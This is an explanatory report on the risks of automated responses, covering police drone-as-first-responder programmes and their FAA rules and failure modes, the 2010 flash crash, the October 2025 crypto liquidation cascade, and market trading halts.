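A programme that needs a pilot for every drone becomes hard to staff as it grows. Bry told the conference that a network of 15 docks might manage with 15 operators, but that the 168 operators needed for 168 docks would fill a gymnasium. In September 2025, the FAA allowed Las Vegas police to have one pilot supervise up to four Skydio drones. Player and Stoltz, who work for Skydio, report in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that twelve more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, received similar permission in March 2026. Bry later said that more than 100 agencies were enabled for such flights, but he did not say how many were using the permission.

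The pilot sees every drone on one map, with live video from each, and can take control of any drone with a click. The pilot can also command all the drones to pause, descend or land at the same time. One pilot can supervise several drones well when one is flying home while another heads to a new call, or when a fresh drone relieves one with a low battery. Supervising them is much harder if two scenes become dangerous at the same moment, since nobody can watch two videos closely at once.

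The FAA requires applicants to show that one pilot can supervise several drones without making flights less safe. Skydio describes the new approval process as "streamlined", but *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* (Zoldi) quotes FAA officials as saying they were still reviewing public safety applications case by case, typically allowing about four drones per pilot. The detailed conditions of the approvals aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what evidence convinced the regulator.

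Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports that the waiver allows Sunflower Labs, a private security company, to have one pilot supervise six drones in flight. The company says this could support at least 18 installed drones per pilot, because each flies for at most eight hours a day. That calculation works if the flights are spread evenly. If a storm set off alarms at ten properties at once, one pilot could not supervise a drone at each of them, when customers would most want one.

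Bry called reliability the most important feature of a drone that has to work without anyone at the dock. He said that when Skydio introduced its current dock, drones failed to land back inside it on about one flight in 100. The rate is now about one in 1,000, and the goal is one in 10,000. These are the company's own round numbers, and they cover only the last step of a flight. Las Vegas police made more than 10,000 flights in 2025. A programme of that size would have about 100 failed dockings a year at the original rate and about 10 at the current one. After a failed docking, the drone usually lands somewhere else without crashing, and someone has to collect it.

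### What US aviation rules allow

US rules for small drones normally require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. A DFR programme needs a waiver to fly farther, and since April 2025 the FAA has approved most applications from public safety agencies within a week. FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes two main kinds:

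- About 87% of applicants seek permission to fly low, generally up to 200 feet, where buildings and trees keep most crewed aircraft away.
- The other 13% have approved equipment for detecting other aircraft, such as radar, and can fly up to 400 feet.

Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (2026) described the same two tiers as current in September 2026. The standard waiver is based on one pilot per drone, so even a drone that launches itself needs a qualified person responsible for the flight.

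To fly over people outside life-threatening emergencies, most police drones need either a parachute or a design that meets FAA safety categories. The FAA notes that not every call is such an emergency, and advises agencies that plan to send a drone to every call to equip it accordingly. If software launches a drone on every high-priority call, it will send some over people for calls that turn out to be trivial.

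John Meehan, an FAA official, told police and fire agencies that some of their applications "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders. A drone may save an officer from entering a dangerous street, but it still flies over the other people there. Meehan said the agency would be reluctant to approve anything that makes people on the ground less safe, even to protect officers.

New rules, called Part 108, would replace many individual waivers with standard requirements for flying drones beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version was still under federal review. Some police and fire agencies fear the new rules. Jason Day, writing for the trade publication Autonomy Global, objects that the draft would impose costs without funding and undo the work that agencies such as the Fort Wayne police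 did to get their waivers.

### How a drone response can fail

#### The wrong place

If transcription software gets an address wrong, or the caller has driven away from the scene before phoning, a drone that follows the map marker or the phone's coordinates will quickly arrive at the wrong place. The people there lose some privacy, but the greater danger is to the person who needs help, because a pilot who sees a quiet street may conclude that the call was mistaken.

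Address errors matter more as police use drones to close calls. Police in Arlington, Texas, sometimes clear a call from drone video before any officer arrives. This saves time if the drone is in the right place, but if the address is wrong, police could miss an emergency. Even at the right address, an emergency indoors may not be visible from above. A sensible rule would be to confirm the address with the caller before cancelling the patrol car, and to keep the car coming if nobody can reach the caller.

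#### Lost communications

Skydio's drones return automatically if they lose their connection, and deploy a parachute if they go out of control. These defaults are reasonable for people on the ground, but they cost police their view of the scene, perhaps when they need it most. If all four of a pilot's drones depend on one mobile network, a network failure could send them all home at once, which is a common-cause failure.

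Crowds and emergencies put the most strain on cellular networks. Dallas police flew a drone over a fan festival during the 2026 World Cup, and one lesson Graves drew was to give the drone's radio priority on those networks. Dense cities also add radio interference.

#### Crewed aircraft

Most drones with permission to fly out of their operator's sight avoid other aircraft by listening for ADS-B, a signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its position. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that this method can miss aircraft because gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to broadcast, and the FAA lets some police and military aircraft switch their signal off. Pilots' groups told GAO it would be safest to add a camera, microphones or ground radar.

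The system also works in only one direction. Federal rules generally bar small drones from broadcasting ADS-B, partly because so many of them would overload the frequencies. A helicopter pilot therefore can't see a police drone on the ADS-B display, and two drones can't detect each other this way. Redmond police plan to install ground radar because nearby companies want to start drone deliveries. GAO recommended that the FAA set out concrete steps towards two-way communication, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

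In August 2021, a York Regional Police drone struck a Cessna that was coming in to land at Buttonville airport, near Toronto. Nobody was hurt. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the drone's pilot, who was flying only one drone, had probably been too busy to watch the aircraft and listen to the radio properly.

Accident rates in DFR programmes are difficult to work out. US agencies must report accidents and incidents to the FAA, but the waiver doesn't require them to report their flights regularly, so a list of accidents alone wouldn't give a rate.

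#### Several drones for one false event

A firework might set off a gunshot detector and prompt three people nearby to call 911. If the software treats the alert and the calls as four separate emergencies, it could send four drones to a harmless noise and reach the limit on how many one pilot may supervise. A real emergency would then have to wait for a drone to return.

A dispatcher would probably realise that the reports describe the same noise. Software has to work this out from their times and locations, much as earthquake systems decide which station readings belong together. It can mistake one noise for several shootings, or merge two real shootings a few streets apart. Limiting automatic launches to one drone per neighbourhood would prevent the first error from sending several drones, as long as a person could override the limit when there really are two shootings.

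#### Video that primes officers

The Dallas pilot's report of a phone probably made the encounter safer. In the earlier simulator experiment, officers were much less likely to shoot a man holding a phone if the dispatcher had mentioned a phone, and much more likely if the dispatcher had mentioned a gun.

A drone pilot who mistakes a phone for a gun could do as much damage as that dispatcher, or more. Officers know that callers panic and exaggerate, but they may trust a colleague who is watching live video. The pilot may see a dark object at an awkward angle from 200 or 400 feet up and, after hearing the 911 call, expect it to be a weapon. Pilots could reduce the risk by describing what they see, such as "a dark object in his right hand", and saying how sure they are. Sending officers the video lets them judge for themselves, but only if someone in the car has time to look.

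### Objections to the cameras

A drone sent to a false alarm may fly safely and still record people who had nothing to do with an emergency. Civil-liberties groups worry about these recordings, about data security and about police gradually using the drones for general surveillance. In New York, a watchdog reported that police drone flights had risen by 3,200% and warned of unchecked surveillance. The number of flights doesn't show how many were unjustified, but at that scale even a small share would affect many people.

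Police policies in Brookhaven, Chula Vista and Montgomery County, Maryland, prohibit random surveillance and deliberate recording where people can reasonably expect privacy. At least 18 US states require a warrant for police to use drones for surveillance or to gather evidence, and most make exceptions for emergencies. Automatic launches make those exceptions harder to apply, because the drone starts filming before anyone has judged whether an emergency exists.

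Local politicians have sometimes rejected the drones. Portland, Maine, rejected a police drone programme in November 2025 but approved a drone purchase the following March. A 6–6 vote in Minneapolis ended a free trial of Skydio's drones in July 2026, but the dispute was mainly about the company's links to US immigration enforcement and to Israel, so the vote is weak evidence of what residents think of drones answering 911 calls.

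### Machines that intervene

Some drones can also intervene. BRINC's Responder drone can drop a defibrillator or naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and others carry loudspeakers and bright lights that may scare off a burglar. Delivering naloxone does no harm if nobody has overdosed. The earlier decision rule can therefore justify making such deliveries before human review even when most triggers are false, provided that the drone doesn't hit anyone.

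The case for launching aircraft automatically is less clear for fires. In 2024, the helicopter maker Sikorsky and a start-up called Rain demonstrated an autonomous Black Hawk that found a small test fire and dropped water on it. A person gave the order to start, so the demonstration did not test automatic launch. Supporters reasonably argue that a fast first drop could stop a fire from growing large, and water dropped on an empty hillside does little damage if the alarm is false. But a full-sized helicopter is far more dangerous than a camera drone if it fails, and other aircraft often fly near fires.

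Robots can take risks indoors in place of officers. Skydio's small R10 drone can go through a doorway first while an operator controls it from elsewhere. Skydio's CEO, Adam Bry, showed a video of a suspect hitting one and said it was better for the suspect to beat up a drone than a person. Using a robot gives officers and suspects more time, because officers don't have to decide whether to shoot to protect a machine.

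Robots can also carry weapons. In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. People controlled the robot remotely and decided to detonate the explosive. Supporters said the robot protected officers from a gunman who was still dangerous, while critics feared that police would choose to kill more readily if they could do it from a safe distance. The DFR policies in Brookhaven, Chula Vista and Montgomery County forbid weapons on drones.

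After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the police equipment company Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones meant to stop shooters. Nine members of its AI ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project. Those who resigned doubted that the drones could solve the problem of mass shootings and worried about the surveillance the plan would need.

Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Texas, now offers drones that are kept inside a school so that remote pilots can fly them at an attacker. The pilots can use sirens and pepper spray or ram the attacker. The company argues that a shooter can kill many people before police arrive, and that a drone already in the corridor could reach the shooter much sooner.

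If the attacker is real, acting a few seconds sooner may save several lives. But pepper spray or a collision could seriously injure an innocent student, and most camera alerts for weapons are false. A pilot flying a drone towards Taki Allen at Kenwood High School would have had to recognise a bag of Doritos on a moving video feed while believing that children might die if he hesitated. A school could reduce that pressure by launching the drone at once with its weapons disabled, and enabling them only after the pilot and someone in the building have both confirmed a shooter. Confirmation would take a few seconds in a real attack, but the drone could use that time to fly to the scene.

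## How automatic responses feed on each other: the flash crashes

A drone sent to a false alarm usually causes harm only once, but automatic responses can do much more harm when they cascade, with each action creating the conditions that trigger the next. Financial markets provide the best-documented examples because exchanges record the time and price of every trade. In a flash crash, prices plunge and then mostly recover within minutes.

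### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010 began in the market for E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors can hedge their shares by selling E-Minis, because they gain on the contracts if the shares fall. The main account of the day is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares.

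Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. Unfilled orders to buy E-Minis fell from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It had set its algorithm to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the company had taken more than five hours, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account.

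High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts. As a group they rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so after accumulating about 3,300 they began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while cutting their holdings by about 2,000. This trading counted as volume, so the fund company's algorithm sold faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

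In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, but added only about 200 to their holdings because they were passing the same contracts to one another. Waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped by another 1.7%. An automatic safeguard at CME Group, which runs the exchange, then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

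The fall had already spread to shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, were buying the cheap futures while selling shares or index funds. This pushed share prices down almost as fast as futures prices.

Safety measures then made the fall in shares worse. Many market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. Many of these systems paused at around 2:45. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed trading with worse prices, and many withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but could keep up with only some shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

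Each pause happened automatically, with human review afterward, and made sense for the individual firm. But other investors depended on those firms' offers to buy. When many firms paused together, prices fell further, which gave the remaining firms more reason to pause.

Falling prices also set off stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell a share once it drops to a chosen price. When there were no real buyers, some of these orders were filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market price because they must always quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

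Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel them. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, and most prices had recovered by 3 p.m.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators didn't name the seller, but Reuters' *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* (2010) identified it from CME documents as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The company told Fortune (2010) that it was simply hedging. It also denied that its trades had set off the fall, according to Financial Planning's *Waddell Mutual Fund Among First ‘Flash Crash’ Trades*.

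CME Group (2010) defended the sale as legitimate and pointed out that it made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. It said the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the last claim fits the regulators' figures, which show the algorithm had sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

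The 5% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the total includes contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. In *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* (Gensler, 2010), the CFTC's chairman compared this trading to a tennis rally, which can go on for a long time before anyone wins the point. The volume of trading mattered less than finding buyers who would keep the contracts.

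According to Gensler's figures, the company sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low, and other investors who meant to hold their positions overnight sold a net 45,000. Buyers who also meant to hold overnight took only about 50,000, so sellers had to find other buyers for about 30,000. As a rough estimate, without the company's sale, the overnight buyers would have bought slightly more contracts than the other investors sold.

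The sale could therefore have made the difference, but the sum doesn't prove that it did. Some buyers came in only because the price had fallen, and they might have bought less in a calmer market. The other investors were also selling at roughly eight times the rate of the previous three days, so the market was under strain anyway. Another CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010), concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

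Academic studies support that view, although they emphasise different parts of the chain:

- Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of individual E-Mini transactions. In slides presenting this research, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. Behaviour that is harmless on a normal day can still amplify a very large sale.
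- *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites simulations in which having fewer high-frequency traders, or a smaller sell order, greatly reduced the fall. This suggests that the size of the sale and the reselling both mattered.
- Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, blame a breakdown in arbitrage between markets, which left a large seller dependent on the buyers in one place. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports their finding that the first shares to lose their price links between exchanges were also the first to crash.
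- *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) describes a theory by Cespa and Foucault in which traders judge one asset partly by the price of another. If few people are trading the first asset, its price tells them less, so they become more cautious about the second, and caution spreads.

The regulators say arbitrageurs spread the crash, while Menkveld and Yueshen blame the arbitrageurs' absence. These accounts can both be true, but of different minutes. Arbitrage carried the fall from futures to shares, and when it later failed, some sellers had almost nobody to sell to.

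In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofers place large orders they intend to cancel, to make other traders see selling pressure that isn't real. CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had already concluded the futures market did not cause the crash, but said it would look at any new information.

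Large fake sell orders could have discouraged buyers and made the shortage worse, but they don't explain the reselling or the market makers' pauses. A prosecutor can also prove that someone manipulated a market without proving that the manipulation caused a crash.

### When selling creates more selling

A simple model shows how the algorithm's rule could become dangerous. Let V0 be the number of contracts that others would trade each minute without the large seller. The algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, V(t−1). If fast traders then resell each of those contracts m times within the minute, every contract the algorithm sells produces 1 + m trades. The volume in minute t is:

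V(t) = V0 + 0.09(1 + m)V(t−1)

The feedback factor, 0.09(1 + m), is the number of extra trades that each trade in one minute causes in the next. If m is 5, the factor is 0.54, and volume that starts at 100 contracts a minute rises to 154, then 183, then 199. Each increase is about half the one before, so volume levels off. Setting V(t) equal to V(t−1) gives the final level, V0/(1 − 0.54), or about 2.2 times V0.

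| Resales per contract (m) | Feedback factor | Volume after 10 minutes | Eventual volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.1 × V0 | 1.1 × V0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.2 × V0 | 2.2 × V0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 6.9 × V0 | 10 × V0 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 27 × V0 | Grows without limit |

A burst of trading dies down if the factor is below 1, but once the factor passes 1, which happens when m is about 10.1, each minute is busier than the last. Traders and regulators might see little sign of danger beforehand, since going from no resales to five only doubles the volume.

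This is only an illustration, because the real order stopped at 75,000 contracts and traders don't resell at a constant rate. In the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, which suggests that the reselling rate can briefly rise far above ten. But many of those contracts came from other sellers, so 135 is not an estimate of m.

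When trading accelerates, the 9% rule can produce a share below 5%, as in CME's figure. If volume doubles in a minute, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new. So the figure doesn't establish that the feedback was weaker than in the model. It would have been weaker if the algorithm had aimed to sell only 5% of volume, because m would then have to exceed 19 for growth without limit.

The rule treated a busy market as one that could absorb more sales, even though much of the activity came from firms trying to resell what they had just bought. Gensler said the order was effectively on "auto-pilot" and asked whether brokers should have to put price or volume limits on such algorithms. A price limit would have broken the loop by stopping the algorithm's sales once the price fell far enough, however busy the market was.

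### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, an unexpected announcement of 100% US tariffs on Chinese imports set off the largest wave of forced sales yet recorded in crypto markets. *Where does the criticality live* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in roughly 1.6 million accounts within a few hours. These totals come from a commercial data company, not a regulator.

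Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on the price of a cryptocurrency. Traders can borrow heavily to make these bets. Chitra (2026), in *Autodeleveraging*, says that some exchanges allow positions up to 125 times the trader's own money, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share index futures at CME.

Chitra gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 as collateral for a $10,000 bet that a price will rise. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange automatically closes (liquidates) the position after a fall of about 9%. If the exchange sells in time, about $100 of the collateral is left.

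Liquidation protects the exchange, just as a pause protected each market maker in 2010. But a forced sale accepts whatever price is available. This pushes the price down towards the level at which the exchange must liquidate the next trader, so liquidation rules can make the whole market fall further.

The first trigger, the tariff announcement, was real and gave traders reason to sell. A cascade that starts with a correct response to real news can still do far more damage than the news alone.

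#### When the losers can't pay

Suppose the price in Chitra's example falls by 12% before the exchange can sell. The position has lost $1,200, but the trader put up only $1,000. The exchange pays winning traders with money from losing ones, so it is $200 short. It first covers the gap from its reserves, usually an insurance fund. If those run out, it turns to auto-deleveraging, an emergency rule that closes the positions of traders on the winning side.

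To choose whose position to close, most exchanges use a formula that the exchange BitMEX introduced in 2016. It multiplies each trader's percentage profit by the trader's leverage, which is the size of the position relative to the trader's own money. A trader with a 50% profit and tenfold leverage scores 5, while one with an 80% profit and twofold leverage scores 1.6. The exchange closes the highest-scoring trader's whole position before moving on to the next (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026, *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*).

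The traders chosen have done nothing wrong, and no person reviews the decision. Chitra describes the closures as irreversible. Some of the traders may have been hedging. If someone who owns Bitcoin has bet on a fall to offset losses, closing the bet leaves them exposed to further falls, and they may sell the Bitcoin. A rule that stops losses on one exchange could therefore add to selling elsewhere.

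#### What the reconstructions found

The best evidence comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public ledger. Chitra, who works at the crypto risk company Gauntlet, found that Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. He estimates that it took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the losses.

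Campbell and colleagues point out that Chitra models auto-deleveraging as taking a share of traders' profits, whereas exchanges close positions at a set price. If that price is fair, traders keep the profit they have made and lose only the chance of more. Many of the closed positions were bets on a fall, and Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis by Jia and colleagues which found that the exchange closed them when prices were near their lowest. The owners may have done better than if they had held on, although results varied because the closures came in several waves. Chitra's figure is therefore a comparison with an ideal rule and does not measure traders' actual losses.

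Campbell and colleagues propose reducing the most highly leveraged positions first, a little at a time, until those accounts all have the same leverage. They applied a version of this to Hyperliquid's data from October 2025 and found that it would have left the exchange with lower expected losses than Hyperliquid's own approach, which tended to close positions completely, with little regard to leverage. A method designed to minimise expected losses should do well on that measure, so the result doesn't show that traders would find it fairer.

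Heavy forced selling happened again on 30 January 2026, when exchanges liquidated more than $2.56 billion of leveraged positions, according to Campbell and colleagues.

### How many liquidations does each one cause?

The branching ratio is the average number of further liquidations that each liquidation causes. Researchers often measure it in dollars, as the value of further forced sales that each dollar of forced sales sets off. It works like the feedback factor in the 2010 model. If the ratio is λ and the first forced sales are worth S, the total is:

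S + λS + λ²S + ... = S/(1 − λ)

This holds only if λ is below 1. At 0.5, the cascade doubles the original sales, and at 0.9 it multiplies them by ten. At 1 or more, the selling continues until the exchange runs out of positions to liquidate or something else stops it.

In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) calculated Hyperliquid's branching ratio, the dollars of further forced sales that each dollar of forced sales set off. In the worst half-hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%. A 1% fall forced about $59 million of further sales, so a 0.33% fall forced about $20 million, giving a ratio of about 0.2.

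| Period (UTC) | Forced sales in the open market | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October, before the crash | $80 million | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | $55 million | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | $644 million | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | $71 million | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | $1 million | 0.03 |

The ratio peaked far below 1. By this measure, the record cascade on Hyperliquid was mostly a huge initial shock, and further liquidations enlarged it by only about a quarter.

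Garcia Seuma's second estimate compares the $644 million of forced sales in the first half-hour with the $733 million in the whole episode, which gives a ratio of about 0.12. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts all sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock. Forced sales can follow one another within seconds, so much of the chain reaction may have happened in that time. A third estimate, based on the timing of forced sales, fell during the worst of the crash instead of rising, but it gives misleadingly high values even in calm markets.

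Hyperliquid's design also kept the ratio down. The exchange has a backstop fund that takes over failing positions so that they don't have to be sold in the open market. The fund absorbed about 63% of the forced selling, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute, 21:19 UTC.

Without the backstop, the forced sales reaching the market would have been about 2.7 times as large. If each dollar of sales had still moved the price by the same amount, the ratio would have been about 0.5 and the cascade would have doubled the initial shock. The true effect could have been larger, because buyers become scarcer as forced sales increase.

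The greatest uncertainty is that Garcia Seuma measured only one exchange. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower the price on Binance, a larger exchange, and cause liquidations there that his calculation leaves out. His data cover about $2 billion in forced sales, roughly a tenth of the total reported across all exchanges. The ratio for the whole market could therefore be much higher than the 0.2 estimated for Hyperliquid. The estimate also comes from a single-author preprint about one crash.

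Garcia Seuma studied seven large crypto crashes and found no reliable sign that could warn supervisors of a cascade. A pattern in borrowing and order flow appeared before the October 2025 crash but was mostly absent before the August 2024 crash. The balance between aggressive buying and selling did become less variable before all six crashes with suitable data, but this change was too weak to predict any particular crash. Once the forced selling began in October 2025, 88% of it took place within 30 minutes.

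### Could alerts and drones set off a cascade?

A cascade needs several systems that react to the same signal, reactions that strengthen that signal, and steps that happen too fast for people to review. In 2010, the algorithm sold faster as trading volume rose, and its own sales added to that volume. In 2025, forced sales lowered the price, which triggered more liquidations.

The table applies these conditions to the systems in earlier sections.

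| System | Shared signal? | Does the action strengthen the signal? | Faster than review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling algorithm, 2010 | Yes, trading volume | Yes, sales add to volume | Yes |
| Market makers' pauses, 2010 | Yes, share prices | Yes, fewer buyers mean lower prices | Yes |
| Crypto liquidations, 2025 | Yes, the market price | Yes, forced sales lower the price | Yes |
| ShakeAlert | Yes, one network's readings | No, people taking cover don't move seismometers | Yes |
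| Android earthquake alerts | Yes, shaking phones | Possibly, alerts make phones vibrate | Yes |
| School weapon alerts | Partly, many people get the same alert | Possibly, armed officers could prompt new alerts | Usually not |
| Police drones in Dallas | Partly, several calls about one event | Weakly, a drone might prompt new calls | No, a pilot decides |

ShakeAlert can send one false alert to millions of people, but the alert doesn't make the system's sensors report another earthquake, so the harm can be widespread without compounding.

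Google's Android system comes closer to meeting all the conditions. A mass notification once made so many phones vibrate that the system falsely detected an earthquake. Vibrations from an earthquake alert could in theory also be detected as shaking and trigger another alert. During the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, however, vibrations from the system's own alerts disturbed its measurements and contributed to alerts that were too weak. Google says it has fixed the problem. One simple protection would be to ignore a phone's motion sensor for a few seconds after the phone receives an alert.

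A weapon alert could feed on itself in a different way. If armed officers enter a school, the cameras may detect their guns, and frightened students may call 911 to report people with weapons. Dispatchers who don't recognise the cause could take these reports as confirmation and send more officers. Each step takes minutes and passes through at least one person, so there is time to stop the escalation. But people can also restart a response that reviewers have cancelled, as happened at Kenwood High School.

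Drones are unlikely to produce a runaway cascade. Suppose one flight in 20 leads a worried neighbour to make a call that brings another drone. The branching ratio is then 0.05, so the total number of flights rises by about 5%. For the number to keep growing, each flight would have to cause at least one more on average, and even then the police would soon run out of drones. Several drones sent to the same firework would be one event counted several times, because none of the flights would have caused another.

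Cascades can also pass between systems that different organisations built for different purposes. In 2013, someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false alert about explosions at the White House. INSEAD Knowledge lists the market's reaction as a flash crash. The news agency's alerts were not meant to control trading, so engineers looking for possible cascades need to know which other automatic systems use their alerts, including systems they don't run.

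## Automatic trading halts that calm or worsen a fall

The five-second pause in E-Mini trading on 6 May 2010 may have ended the worst of that day's fall. CME Group's software imposed it because the price had dropped rapidly by 5%. The pause interrupted the reselling among high-frequency traders and gave slower buyers time to place orders. The price might have started rising anyway, since it had fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters. But even a small benefit would have justified the pause, because it was too short to disrupt other traders much.

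The halt designed for the entire US stock market did not trigger during the crash that day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges with advice from trading firms, explains that the rule then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies. The Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rule allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m., and the crash began at 2:32.

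Halts can also be triggered falsely. Exchanges designed them for breakdowns in trading, when sellers can't find buyers at any reasonable price. But a fall in price is usually what triggers them, and prices also fall on bad news when the market is working normally. A halt in that case is a false trigger even though the fall is real, and it stops people from trading when they may most need to.

### The rules, with a worked example

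After the 2010 crash, US exchanges first tried pausing trading in any stock whose price moved sharply. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes how they soon proposed replacing these pauses with Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD), which also blocks trades outside a price band. A working band prevents a $40 share from selling for a penny, as some shares did in 2010.

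For large companies and heavily traded funds, the band extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes' trades. For most other shares, it extends 10% either way. Shares that cost $3 or less have wider bands.

In the earlier example of a $25 share, suppose bad news pushes the lowest asking price down to the $23.75 limit. Shares can still trade at that price, and the five-minute pause begins only if buyers haven't taken all the shares on offer within 15 seconds. After the pause, the listing exchange reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and looks for a single price at which to match them.

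Because the band follows recent prices, a share can fall a long way without triggering a trading pause if it falls slowly. In a steady decline, the five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago, so a share has to fall about 2% a minute to get 5% below that average. A share that fell 1% a minute for half an hour would lose about a quarter of its value without reaching its limit.

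Slow falls do count towards the market-wide halts, because these compare the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. The table gives the rules in force in late 2026, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee and NYSE.

| Rule | Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LULD, large-company share above $3 | 15 seconds at a limit 5% from the five-minute average | Average $25.00, limits $23.75 and $26.25 | Five-minute pause in that share |
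| Market-wide, Level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% before 3:25 p.m. | Previous close 6,000, halt at 5,580 | All shares stop for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, Level 2 | Down 13% before 3:25 p.m. | Halt at 5,220 | All shares stop for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, Level 3 | Down 20% at any time | Halt at 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each occur only once a day. If the index recovers after a halt at 5,580 and then falls back to that level, trading continues unless the index drops to 5,220. In the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is heaviest, the 5% limit for single shares doubles to 10%.

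### 24 August 2015: when safeguards got in each other's way

On Monday 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy drove down share prices around the world. Before US exchanges opened, E-Mini futures hit their overnight limit of 5% below Friday's close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC's findings, reports that more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below their previous close in the first 15 minutes of trading.

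LULD paused trading 1,278 times that day. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many companies' shares and can be traded on an exchange like a single share. Trading in each product paused more than three times on average, so a single pause often failed to settle the price.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders profit from any gap. When a fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. To do this safely, they must know what those shares are worth and be able to trade them. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the shares the funds held did not start trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange, because of safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off. Traders could only guess what the funds were worth, so they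 had good reason to stop buying them. The funds' prices then fell until LULD paused trading in them too.

One safeguard therefore helped to set off another. A fund becomes harder to price when trading pauses in a share it holds, and if trading in the fund pauses too, investors lose a quick way to trade the whole group of shares.

Late openings explain only part of the disruption. InvestmentNews notes that QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, was extremely volatile even though its holdings are listed on Nasdaq rather than the New York Stock Exchange. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that pauses followed both a surge in trading and a retreat by the firms that usually offer to buy and sell. Funds that normally move with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, probably because investors sell those funds first when they want to get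 out of the whole market quickly.

#### Pauses on the way back up

WisdomTree, which issues such funds, notes in *ETFs* (2016) that LULD paused funds when their prices were recovering as well as when they were falling. This happened partly because, if nobody traded in a fund's opening auction, LULD centred the day's first band on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, however far apart they were.

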